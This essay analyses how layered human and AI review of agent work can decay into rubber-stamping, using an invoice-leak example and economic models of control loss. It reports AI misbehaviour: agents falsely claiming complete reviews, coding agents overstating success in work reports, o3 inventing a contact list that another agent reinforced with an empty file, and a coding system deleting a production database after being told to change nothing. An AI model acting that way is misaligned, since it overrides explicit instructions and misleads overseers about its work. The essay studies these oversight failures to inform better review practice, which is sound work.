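# Delegation cascades: how layered review of AI systems can become rubber-stamping under competitive pressure

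## What is a delegation cascade, and what would it mean to lose control through one?

A delegation cascade is a chain of people and AI systems in which each layer delegates work to the next and judges it mainly by the report it gets back. Every approval step can remain in place but stop catching errors. The term has no settled definition, and researchers discuss all or part of the process as passive loss of control, erosion of control, oversight saturation and gradual disempowerment (the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps of AI adoption).

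### A five-layer example

Suppose a software company wants its customers' invoices to download faster. Several AI worker agents write the code, a reviewing agent checks it, a coordinating agent summarises the results, an engineer approves the summary, and a manager reads a weekly report. An AI agent here is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. It is usually a language model that repeatedly plans, acts and observes the outcome.

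One worker agent speeds up the downloads by keeping temporary copies of recent invoices in a cache, filed by invoice number alone. The old code checked who was asking before it fetched anything. The cache skips that check, so a customer who enters someone else's invoice number gets that person's invoice. All the tests pass because each one logs in as a customer and requests only that customer's own invoices. This is a silent defect, an error that passes every check the reviewer gets to see.

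The worker agent has the fullest record, including the files it opened and the alternatives it dropped, but no account of why the old check was there. The reviewing agent receives the changed lines and the test results, but not that record or the unchanged code that contains the old check. It comments that the cache seems to have no access check of its own and that some earlier step presumably handles this. The comment is correct but hedged, and it appears among thirty others about naming and formatting. The coordinating agent receives the comments on this change and a dozen others, but not the code, and has to write a short summary. It accurately reports that downloads are 60% faster, that all tests pass and that review raised no blocking issues. The engineer reads those three lines. She could follow a link to the code, but the summary gives her no reason to. On Friday the manager reads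 an equally accurate report that the team shipped forty changes with no reported incidents.

The example fits software development much better than customer service, at least as of mid-2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, drew on conversations with companies that deploy agents. It found that commercial coding tools already start worker agents under an orchestrating agent so that sub-tasks can run in parallel, but that companies rarely connect agents by design outside coding. Some customer-facing systems do pass work from one agent to another, but they typically hand over the full original context, so a remark is unlikely to get lost.

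### Terms for review and its failures

A review layer is a person or AI system that must approve the work before it can move on. The invoice chain has only two, the reviewing agent and the engineer. The coordinating agent is not a review layer because it cannot refuse anything, but it decides what the engineer reads, which may matter more.

The engineer is a human in the loop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use that term for arrangements in which people actively take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The manager is closer to a human on the loop, someone who watches a system that runs without waiting for her and steps in if something looks wrong. Neither label is much evidence of safety. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "human in the loop"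 is not a binary safeguard, because each position in a system comes with different information, delays and workload. An engineer counts as in the loop even with only three lines to read and a button to press, rather than the full code and a free afternoon to review it.

Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it enough to know whether it should be refused. The definition depends on what the reviewer knew, so a rubber-stamped change may still be good code. If the agents are competent, most rubber-stamped changes will be good, and the reviewer will get very little feedback that she has stopped reviewing.

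Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI backed by more than 30 countries, cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

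The out-of-the-loop problem is a separate one, in which someone who moves from doing a job to watching a machine do it gradually loses track of what is going on, and then performs badly when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues point to developers who have lost familiarity with the code they must review and struggle to find and fix even simple faults in it. A warning about automation bias might get the engineer to read more sceptically, but it won't help much if she hasn't worked on the invoice code for a year and no longer remembers that it should contain an access check.

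### Lost information and missing review

In the invoice example, the engineer fails because of what the summary left out. Even with an hour to review the same three lines, she would probably still approve the change unless she used the time to read the code. This is information loss between layers. It is related to what economists call control loss, the share of a superior's intentions that is lost as they pass through a hierarchy.

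Review can also disappear because it is slow. Suppose the engineer gets the reviewing agent's full remark, but so many changes arrive each day that she has less than a minute for each. Or suppose the company decides that low-risk changes no longer need her approval, and over the following year it classifies more and more changes as low-risk. The speed penalty of a review step is the output or time a company gives up by keeping it, and a competitor that drops the step avoids that penalty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this as "erosion of control", in which companies replace human managers with AI decision-makers because holding back would put them at an immediate economic disadvantage, without anyone necessarily intending to surrender authority.

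A remedy for one of these two processes may do nothing for the other. A fuller summary doesn't help reviewers who have no time to read it, and extra time does little for those who never learn that there was anything to look for. But each process also makes the other worse. Reviewers who are short of time ask for shorter summaries, which make approval so quick that the time still set aside for review starts to look unnecessary.

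The closest published terms come from Reid and colleagues, who define "oversight saturation" as agent activity overwhelming a reviewer's attention through sheer volume. They describe reviewers who over-trust automated outputs, stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, and scrutinize repeated requests less and less until approval becomes a reflex. Eventually the reviewers may lose the skills the job needs. They note that all this can be well under way long before a failure gets through. They distinguish it from "oversight illegibility", in which planning and communication are scattered across many agents. Each agent's log may be perfectly readable, but no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning, so a reviewer could read them all and still struggle to reconstruct what happened.

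Neither term quite covers a company that deliberately removes its engineer's approval step, which isn't always a mistake. Reid and colleagues list several controls against saturation, including letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions so that people can concentrate on irreversible, novel or high-impact ones. Removing the step can strengthen review or badly weaken it, depending on whether the reviewer spends the freed time examining dangerous changes or shipping more of them.

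None of this requires an AI system to deceive or resist people. In the invoice example, the worker agent hid nothing and the reviewing agent found the problem. Reid and colleagues describe a real error that spread without anyone planning it in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organise an event. When o3 told another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file took its existence as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. This was not a delegation cascade, because the Village had no chain of approvals. But the empty file served the same function as "no blocking issues"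 in the invoice example, because those downstream relied on it in place of something none of them had examined.

Deception would make both processes harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. The engineer cannot tell from a three-line summary whether the remark was left out for brevity or to get the change approved.

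### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes a distinction between "control" and "oversight", which people often use interchangeably, including in regulation. In the paper's usage, control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or works at the level of management and policy, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid the next one. The engineer's power to block the cache is control, and the manager's weekly report is oversight. Oversight meant to prevent harm has to work through control, because a manager who spots something odd on Friday still has to get somebody to stop or change something.

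Whether a person oversees a system or is part of it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the line, or describe both as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, provided the company states plainly what the supervision is for and how it achieves that.

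A cascade can fail to meet that condition. An engineer who approves everything still has a working button and still appears as a control on an organisation chart. Manheim and Homewood write that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined computational decision adds "a veneer of human oversight" to what is essentially an automated process. Asking for approval too late has a similar effect. If an agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control". If the worker agent had already deleted the old invoice archive when the request reached the engineer, her refusal would not have restored it.

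### What counts as losing control

Suppose the company discovers the leak after a week, switches off the cache and sends letters of apology. Published definitions differ on whether that was a loss of control.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that, under this wording, loss of control arguably already happens. They cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The invoice leak might also qualify, since "reliably direct" sets a demanding standard.

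Rubber-stamping alone does not meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside of anyone's control, and that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues complained that this left unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly would count as loss of control, and the 2026 definition includes them.

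*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. From the day the cache went live, the company was unknowingly failing at its goal of keeping customers' invoices private, although every machine involved would have obeyed an order to stop. This definition describes what a cascade does to an organisation better than the other two do, but it is very broad. Chin and colleagues conclude that loss of control in this sense has long been possible, and a firm with a careless filing clerk would seem to have lost control too.

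A narrower sense of losing control, close to the Safety Report's, is more useful for asking whether a cascade could end in catastrophe. In this sense, people have lost control when they can no longer correct or stop AI systems on important matters, or could do so only by accepting prohibitive losses. The invoice company is nowhere near that point. It would be nearer if nobody on the staff could still read the code, if other systems had come to depend on the cache, and if all evidence of a problem reached people through the same chain of summaries.

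Researchers call that kind of outcome passive loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as people delegating important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trusting the systems so strongly that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. In active loss of control, the AI systems themselves work to undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control, but the active kind has had most of the research attention. The 2026 Safety Report states in a footnote that its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind.

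The chapter's main finding was that AI systems as of February 2026 showed early signs of capabilities such as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and blocking countermeasures, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The footnote changes how one should read that finding, because a delegation cascade can happen without these capabilities, as long as systems are right often enough that checking them seems like a poor use of an engineer's time.

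## How much does a reviewer miss by reading only a summary of the layer below?

Economists have a formula for this that is older than AI agents by half a century.

### Williamson's model of control loss

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) tries to explain why firms do not grow without limit by proposing that each level of a hierarchy loses part of what the level above intended, and that these losses multiply. In the model, a subordinate effectively satisfies a fraction α of a superior's intentions. A hierarchy with n levels has n−1 links, so if α is the same at every link, the bottom level satisfies a fraction α^(n−1) of the top level's intentions.

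The invoice company has five levels, so it has four links. If α is 0.95, then 0.95^4, or about 81%, of what the manager wants gets through. If α is 0.90, only about 66% does, so the company loses about a third of what she wants even though each link seems acceptable on its own.

α covers traffic in both directions. On the way down, "make the downloads faster" may arrive without the unspoken "and keep the invoices private". On the way up, the remark about the cache drops out, and the manager bases her next instructions on an incomplete picture. In a passage that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote at length, Williamson gives two causes. Every extra level garbles the information a little more. And an executive whose day is already full can only take in news from a new part of the firm by giving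 up detail about the old parts. He expected both losses even in a firm where everyone shares the same goals.

A firm will accept this as long as the extra output from another level is worth more than the extra wages. Suppose each manager supervises ten people and α is 0.95. Adding a level multiplies the workforce, and roughly the wage bill, by 10, but it multiplies useful output by only 9.5. The extra output is worth more at first, but because wages grow faster, another level eventually costs more than it adds.

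Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of the economics that grew out of Williamson's paper, gives the formula for the most profitable number of levels, n*. Rearranged, it shows how much control the most profitable firm keeps:

α^(n*−1) = (w/P) × s/(s−β) × ln s / ln(αs)

Here w is a production worker's wage, P is the price of one worker's output minus the cost of materials, s is the number of people each manager supervises, and β is the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below. The last two factors are usually close to 1. With s = 10, β = 1.5 and α = 0.9, their product is about 1.23. So the control that survives in the most profitable firm is roughly proportional to the wage at the bottom. If that wage halves and nothing else changes, the firm maximizes profit by adding levels until half as much of the owner's intention gets through as before.

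This result counts against the expectation that cheap AI labour will come with tight supervision. It is not a forecast, because the formula holds the product's price fixed and ties managers' pay to workers' pay, whereas an engineer costs far more than the agents below her. But it does mean that a review chain that misses things need not be a mistake, since its owner may have worked out that the misses cost less than the extra output is worth.

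### From lost intentions to lost anomalies

α is an average, and a reviewer usually needs one particular fact. A report can preserve 95% of what happened and omit the only thing that should have stopped the work.

Suppose each summary has a 0.8 probability of keeping an anomaly in the material it covers. The manager learns about the missing access check only if the reviewing agent's comments, the coordinating agent's summary and the engineer's weekly report all mention it, which has a probability of 0.8^3, or about 0.51. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that three fairly careful summarisers can together lose an anomaly about half the time.

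The calculation also assumes that every anomaly is equally likely to survive a summary, so it underestimates survival for some and overestimates it for others. Suppose half of all anomalies look alarming and have a 0.99 probability of surviving each summary, while the other half look dull and have a 0.61 probability. The average is still 0.8. After three summaries, 97% of the alarming anomalies remain but only 23% of the dull ones. Overall survival is about 60%, higher than the simple calculation gives, but nearly all the lost anomalies are ones that nobody recognised as important. The remark about the cache was one of these, since the reviewing agent wrote that some earlier step presumably took care of it.

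There is some evidence that language models sort content in this way. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) passed stories repeatedly through an early version of ChatGPT. Negative and threat-related content survived better than other content, as it does when people retell stories. An exception labelled as a danger may therefore be more likely to survive repeated summarising than one labelled as a probable non-issue.

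Routine content is also more likely to reach the summary because it is repeated. The 60% speed-up appears in the test log, the worker agent's notes and the review, while the missing check appears in one comment. If each mention independently has a 30% chance of reaching the summary, a fact mentioned five times gets through 83% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact mentioned once. The summary's format also matters, because a template with lines only for speed, tests and blocking issues has no place for a concern that falls short of blocking.

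All this assumes that the summariser does not care what the reader concludes. When the party under review writes the summary, a fact's chance of being included depends on whom it embarrasses. Mookherjee describes a 1986 model of this problem by the economist Jean Tirole. An owner hires a supervisor to find out how favourable a worker's conditions were, so that the worker cannot slack and blame the conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing. He cannot forge proof, but he can hide it and report that he found nothing, and the worker has a reason to pay him to do so. The owner cannot tell whether a supervisor who reports nothing is honest or has been paid. In Tirole's solution, she has to reward the supervisor for disclosing bad news, and she weakens the worker's incentives so that there is less to gain from hiding it.

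The summary "No blocking issues" can omit a remark made by the layer below. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because it gives the reader nothing to test against the evidence. A coordinating agent wouldn't need a bribe to leave the remark out, since training that rewarded approved changes would give it a similar reason.

### Serial reproduction and runaway loss

Mookherjee points out that Williamson's model never explains where the losses come from. Williamson motivated the model with the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments on "serial reproduction", published in 1920 and 1932. Bartlett passed descriptive and argumentative passages along a chain of people, each of whom reproduced the version they received. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few reproductions, incidents swapped places, and some conclusions were reversed. In a version with drawings, a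 sketch of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people in turn copied the previous person's drawing.

Bartlett also found that participants were often quite satisfied with their work, believing they had passed on everything important and left out at most a few unimportant details. If the same is true of people summarising work, asking them whether their summaries are complete won't reveal much.

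A chain of AI agents probably distorts material less than Bartlett's experiments did, because his participants had to work from memory. An agent can have the full text in front of it as it writes and can quote a sentence exactly. But an agent that receives only the previous summary can't check it against the original, just as a participant who saw only the previous drawing of the owl couldn't.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn turned Williamson's static model into one that unfolds over time. Their simulation has one boss and one worker, who are honest and want the same thing, and the boss begins with perfect information. In each cycle, she gives orders and asks questions that can only be as good as her current knowledge. Random noise garbles a little of each message. The worker answers her questions as he understood them and adds a small, fixed amount of unrequested information. The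 boss bases the next round on his answer.

In eight of ten runs, each lasting 100 periods, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. It also collapsed in the other two when they ran for longer. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn conjecture that every organisation eventually reaches a point where the boss cannot repair anything because she no longer has the information to diagnose what is wrong.

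An earlier version of their model produced no collapse. In it, the quality of the worker's answer was proportional to the quality of the question. They judged this unrealistic, because experiments suggest that people distort material more when it makes less sense to them, so they raised the quality of the question to the power of 1.2. This lowers high values slightly and low values much more, so 0.9 becomes 0.88 but 0.2 becomes 0.145. When the boss's information is nearly perfect, the exponent widens any gap between it and perfect information by about a fifth per cycle, while the worker's unrequested information closes the gap by a fixed 0.003 in the published code. The two effects balance at a gap of about 1.5%. Beyond that point the gap tends to keep growing, and a single bad message can lose up to 2% at the code's noise setting.

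The collapse therefore depends heavily on one assumed exponent and on a boss who never responds to trouble by checking the work herself. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that the model does not prove anything, that cross-checking several sources would postpone the collapse, and that their claim about the long run cannot be directly falsified. Still, they have identified a real weakness in relying on summaries and follow-up questions. The engineer who has forgotten that the old code checked who was making a request will not think to ask whether the new code does.

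### Two objections from economics

Marris and Mueller (1980) argued that errors need not accumulate, because a well-monitored level can partly correct the errors in the message it receives. In their model, organisations can then grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original, however good the monitoring is.

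That reply holds only when the monitor has nothing but the copy to look at. If the engineer opens the code, or logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice, her report to the manager can be more accurate than the summary she received. The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone in the chain has independent access to the work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also criticise Marris and Mueller for adding errors linearly instead of compounding them. Over a few levels the difference is small, and compounding gives the slightly smaller loss. Four losses of 5% leave 80% when added and 81% when compounded.

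Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, made a different argument against the idea of control loss. In their model, workers choose how much of the week to spend working, and a supervisor who catches one of them shirking withholds pay for the missing time. If workers cannot tell when the supervisor is watching, a moderate chance of inspection is enough to keep them working. The owner can apply the same arrangement to every layer of supervisors. As long as she earns more by supervising one layer of workers than by doing the work herself, she can increase her profit without limit by adding layers.

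If workers know when the supervisor is watching, they work only then. Each hour of work then requires an hour of supervision, which requires another hour of supervision from the layer above, and the owner soon runs out of time to supervise. In this model, the number of layers matters much less than whether inspections are a surprise.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make two objections to Calvo and Wellisz. They say that Calvo and Wellisz treat control as a matter of effort ("the whip"), when it also depends on whether the effort goes in the right direction ("the reins"). They also cite Camacho and White (1981), *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, as a mathematical refutation. The second objection looks doubtful, since Mookherjee's survey still treats Calvo and Wellisz's result as sound almost three decades later and describes several more realistic variants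 in which it holds. A later model by Yingyi Qian does limit the size of the firm, but Mookherjee notes that it does so by adding an unexplained further loss at each level.

Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors report their findings honestly and that no messages are garbled. Their model shows that a tall hierarchy can keep people working hard, but everyone in the invoice chain could be working as hard as they can and the access check would still be missing.

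### What repeated handling does to a text

In 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built an early chain of AI summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* describes how they trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise the summaries, and so on until one summary of the book remained. People could judge the model's work quickly without having read the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books.

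GPT-3 is long obsolete, so that 5% doesn't show what current models can do, but the method still illustrates a limit on this kind of supervision. Someone who compares a summary with the summaries beneath it can confirm that it follows from them, but can't discover what they left out. If a detail in chapter two only becomes important in chapter thirty, the first summary may drop it for good reasons, and no later comparison will reveal the omission.

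Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on repeated edits to documents from 52 professional fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation. The model made each edit and then reversed it, so a model that made no errors would finish with the original document. The strongest models in the test (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions, and weaker models did worse.

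Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so most steps may contain nothing for a spot-checking reviewer to find. This is worse for the reviewer than if the loss were spread evenly, but even then each interaction would preserve about 98.6% of the document, and a reviewer who checked one step would almost always see good work.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 iterations, but under 1% on average for Python code. The researchers emphasise that the benchmark is a stress test with simple tools and little human checking between steps, and that production systems can reduce the damage by verifying their own work. The study also measured editing rather than summarising, so its percentages cannot directly replace the 0.8 in the anomaly calculation. For the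 invoice company, the Python result is reassuring about the code itself, but not about the prose in which agents describe the code to people.

### How accurate are agents' reports of their own work?

So far the worry has been that true information disappears on its way up. A report can also be false when it sets out.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents five realistic review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the files fitted within each model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The researchers prompted the agents to report how they had scoped their review, then used the log of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened. They applied a lenient standard, giving an agent credit for a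 file if it had seen a single line found only in that file.

Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. An incomplete review may be acceptable if the reviewer admits to it, but agents did so in only about a fifth of these runs. In 52.8% of them, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Of all 1,140 runs, more than half ended with a response that misled the reader about what the agent had examined.

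The models misled readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only about 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 66%. Grok admitted its gaps less often than Opus did, yet it would seem more reliable to a reader who looked only for false statements.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review had read less, and they missed the defects planted by the researchers at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The files they skipped therefore included some that mattered. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because another language model classified the final responses and five scenarios are a small sample of review work, but the file counts came directly from the logs.

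The experiment also included a short delegation chain, in which agents had to hand parts of the review to subagents. These agents covered more files, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite a system card in which Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

Benchmarks can differ from ordinary work, but a study of real conversations supports the same conclusion. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of exchanges between developers and coding agents. One researcher checked the reports against the record of what the agent had done, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). They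 did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it.

Yang and colleagues studied 339 such claims from cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, a user reported that an application could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run because each block began with a comment. A reviewer who only confirmed that the agent had changed the code would have missed the problem.

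These cases overrepresent mistakes that users can notice, because a case entered the collection only if someone objected. A user whose server restarted without errors had no reason to complain about anything else in the report. Handling a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time, which gives some idea of how much work the engineer would take on if she questioned every summary.

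The same researchers built a detector that compares a report with the log of the work behind it. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that balances performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model, also given the log but simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, scored about 13 points lower. Much of the evidence against the false claims was therefore already in the log, one level below the report.

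False assurances are more likely than real anomalies to survive repeated summarising. Each summariser has good reason to keep "All files reviewed", which is short, definite and welcome to everyone above. There is less reason to keep the remark about the cache, which is long, hedged and unwelcome. A company could improve its summaries until α was almost 1, and the manager would then receive the false assurance word for word.

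### Signals of approval and reasons that can be checked

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes cybernetic language, which is meant to bring about an action, from epistemic language, which is meant to convey how things are in a way the hearer can check. "Pass the salt" is cybernetic, and an explanation of why a proof works is epistemic. Neither is better than the other, but problems arise when something that looks like an explanation is actually meant to secure approval.

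Lumbroso's example is an agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version". The sentence could be a true account or a way to avoid further questions, and rereading it won't settle which. If the agent also records that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists, a reviewer can check that reason and catch it if it is false.

The distinction matters more as a chain gets longer. In Lumbroso's account, an agent that works for approval learns what its supervisor accepts, which is only an approximation of what the task requires. When agents supervise agents, each layer aims at its own estimate of the next layer's judgement, and the errors compound. Everyone who relays a signal of approval has to take it on trust and learns nothing about the work from it. A retrievable reason does not depend on the relays in the same way, because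 anyone with access and enough knowledge can examine it at any layer. In the anomaly calculation, a reviewer could then find the fact even if the three summaries left it out, provided it remained on file and the reviewer looked.

He proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. In the invoice example, the reviewing agent might have written: "I am letting this pass on the assumption that an earlier step checks who is asking. If none does, block the change." The engineer could test that assumption with one request for another customer's invoice, without needing to understand the cache.

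An agent can invent a plausible condition, so Lumbroso proposes a two-part test. First, someone who took no part in the work reads the record and predicts whether the choice would change if some circumstance were different. Then the same model, without seeing the record, repeats the task once with the original instructions and once with the circumstance changed. If the predictions keep failing, the stated reasons may have had little to do with the choice, although unstable behaviour or missing context could also explain the failures.

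Lumbroso offers an argument with illustrations and acknowledges how little he has tested it. He has not run the two-part test on any case, his positive examples come mostly from his own projects, and he has no comparison with a reviewer who gets only the finished work and its evidence. In his own experience, the practice also decays easily. When he audited ten of the conditions that agents and people had written in live use, all ten stated how hard it would be to reverse the decision, but none stated what would justify reversing it.

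A well-kept record makes checking possible but doesn't ensure that anyone checks. Companies can require someone to open a random sample of raw records. Otherwise, the engineer has to decide for herself whether to follow the link to the raw record, when forty changes are waiting and the summary gives her no particular reason to look further.

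## Why does a reviewer who may refuse stop refusing?

The engineer at the invoice company can block any change and can open the code through a link. If she approves a change after reading only a three-line summary, she may be using her time sensibly, or she may wrongly believe that she has checked it. Economic theory mostly deals with reviewers who know how little they have checked, but experiments repeatedly find reviewers who think they have checked more than they have.

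### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control a company's board, for example, but the board may defer to top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she has little reason to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

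In their model, a boss and a subordinate (in economics, the principal and the agent) choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates them. At least one would do serious harm, so neither wants to pick blindly. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her. With probability E she learns what every project is worth and picks her favourite, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same facts with probability e, and if he does, he proposes his own favourite. On average his favourite is worth αB to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well it serves her interests. If she has learned nothing, she approves his proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a project she chose blindly might be harmful.

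Checking costs her g_P(E), and each extra bit of thoroughness costs more than the last. Her expected payoff is

u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

She should keep raising E until a little more checking costs as much as it brings in. Differentiating with respect to E and setting the result to zero gives

g_P′(E) = (1 − αe)B

The left side is the added burden of checking a little more. On the right, B is what she gets if she is informed, and αeB is what she can expect if she leaves the decision to the subordinate. Checking can add only the difference between them, which shrinks as he becomes more competent or better aligned with her.

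Suppose B is 1 and checking has a cost of E²/2, a simplified form that makes the marginal cost equal to E. Then E = 1 − αe, so she becomes informed half the time when αe is 0.5, but only 5% of the time when αe is 0.95. Doubling the cost of checking halves both figures. When αe is 0.95, checking leaves her only 0.00125 better off than never checking, a hundredth of the gain when αe is 0.5.

Her results may still be better than before. In a version of the model where each serious project is worth either B or nothing to her, she misses out on B when the subordinate doesn't deliver it and she fails to find it herself, which has probability (1 − E)(1 − αe). This falls from 25% to under 5% as αe rises from 0.5 to 0.95, because the subordinate falls short far less often, even though she corrects only one shortfall in twenty instead of one in two.

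The subordinate responds to her choice. If b is what his favourite project is worth to him and g_A(e) is the cost of his effort, he works until

g_A′(e) = (1 − E)b

The subordinate's discoveries matter only when the boss is uninformed, so when she checks less, he puts in more effort, which gives her even less reason to check. Suppose α is 0.5, b is 1, his effort costs e²/2 and her checking costs E². They settle at E = 0.33 and e = 0.67. If her cost doubles to 2E², they settle at 0.14 and 0.86. She checks less than half as much, yet her payoff rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.47, because the subordinate's extra initiative is worth more to her than the control she lost.

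Less checking doesn't always encourage the subordinate, though. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) studies a case in which the subordinate finds an idea and the boss investigates what it would be worth to each of them. If their interests are close enough, her checking mostly weeds out ideas that would have hurt him too, so he works harder when she checks more. The paper's example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one, and whose designers often described his interventions as motivating. The disagreement about motivation matters less for AI agents, because their effort on a task probably doesn't depend on whether they expect a particular engineer to overrule them, unless training has produced a similar response. The boss's half of the model applies to any reviewer with limited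 time.

### Overload and urgency

A boss with several subordinates divides her attention among them. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the cost of checking depends on the total she does across all m subordinates, and with the simplified cost this gives E = (1 − αe)/m. If she has ten subordinates and αe is 0.5 for each, she becomes informed about each one's projects 5% of the time, the same rate as for a single subordinate with αe at 0.95. Her approval record would look much the same whether she was relying on one subordinate's excellent work or was too busy to check the work of ten.

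Aghion and Tirole also argue that a well-run firm will always overload its bosses, in the sense that adding one more subordinate would reduce profit if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. An overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere, which encourages her subordinates to take initiative. They note that she would do better to promise to spend the time on leisure, but nobody would believe her.

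Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the boss can start investigating only when a proposal arrives, and that the product earns nothing until she approves it. Each day of delay costs her αB. In return, she has some chance h of learning enough to choose her favourite project instead, which would earn an extra (1 − α)B on each of the T days before the product becomes obsolete. If one ignores interest, she should approve immediately whenever

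α/(1 − α) ≥ hT

If the reviewer has a 10% chance of learning the answer on the first day and α is 0.5, she should approve anything with a useful life of ten days or less without reading it. If α rises to 0.9, the limit becomes 90 days. Aghion and Tirole cite outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they got involved only when they received it. Their model also allows a subordinate with a self-serving project to hold it back until there is little time to examine it, although a boss who expects this might give late proposals extra attention.

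### Harmful proposals and the people who pay for them

These results depend on the subordinate's proposals being good for the boss on average. In the basic model, an approved proposal is at worst less valuable than another one, so the model doesn't cover outcomes as bad as the invoice leak.

Aghion and Tirole's equation has no term for a loss of this kind, but one is easy to add. Suppose that leaving the decision to the subordinate carries a probability p of a hidden loss L, and that the boss would avoid it if she were informed. Her payoff when uninformed falls by pL, so the condition for how much to check becomes

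g_P′(E) = (1 − αe)B + pL

When αe is 0.95, she checks 5% of the time. If one unchecked approval in a hundred causes a loss 50 times as large as B, then pL is 0.5 and she should check 55% of the time. She should still approve whatever she hasn't checked, because its average value is still positive.

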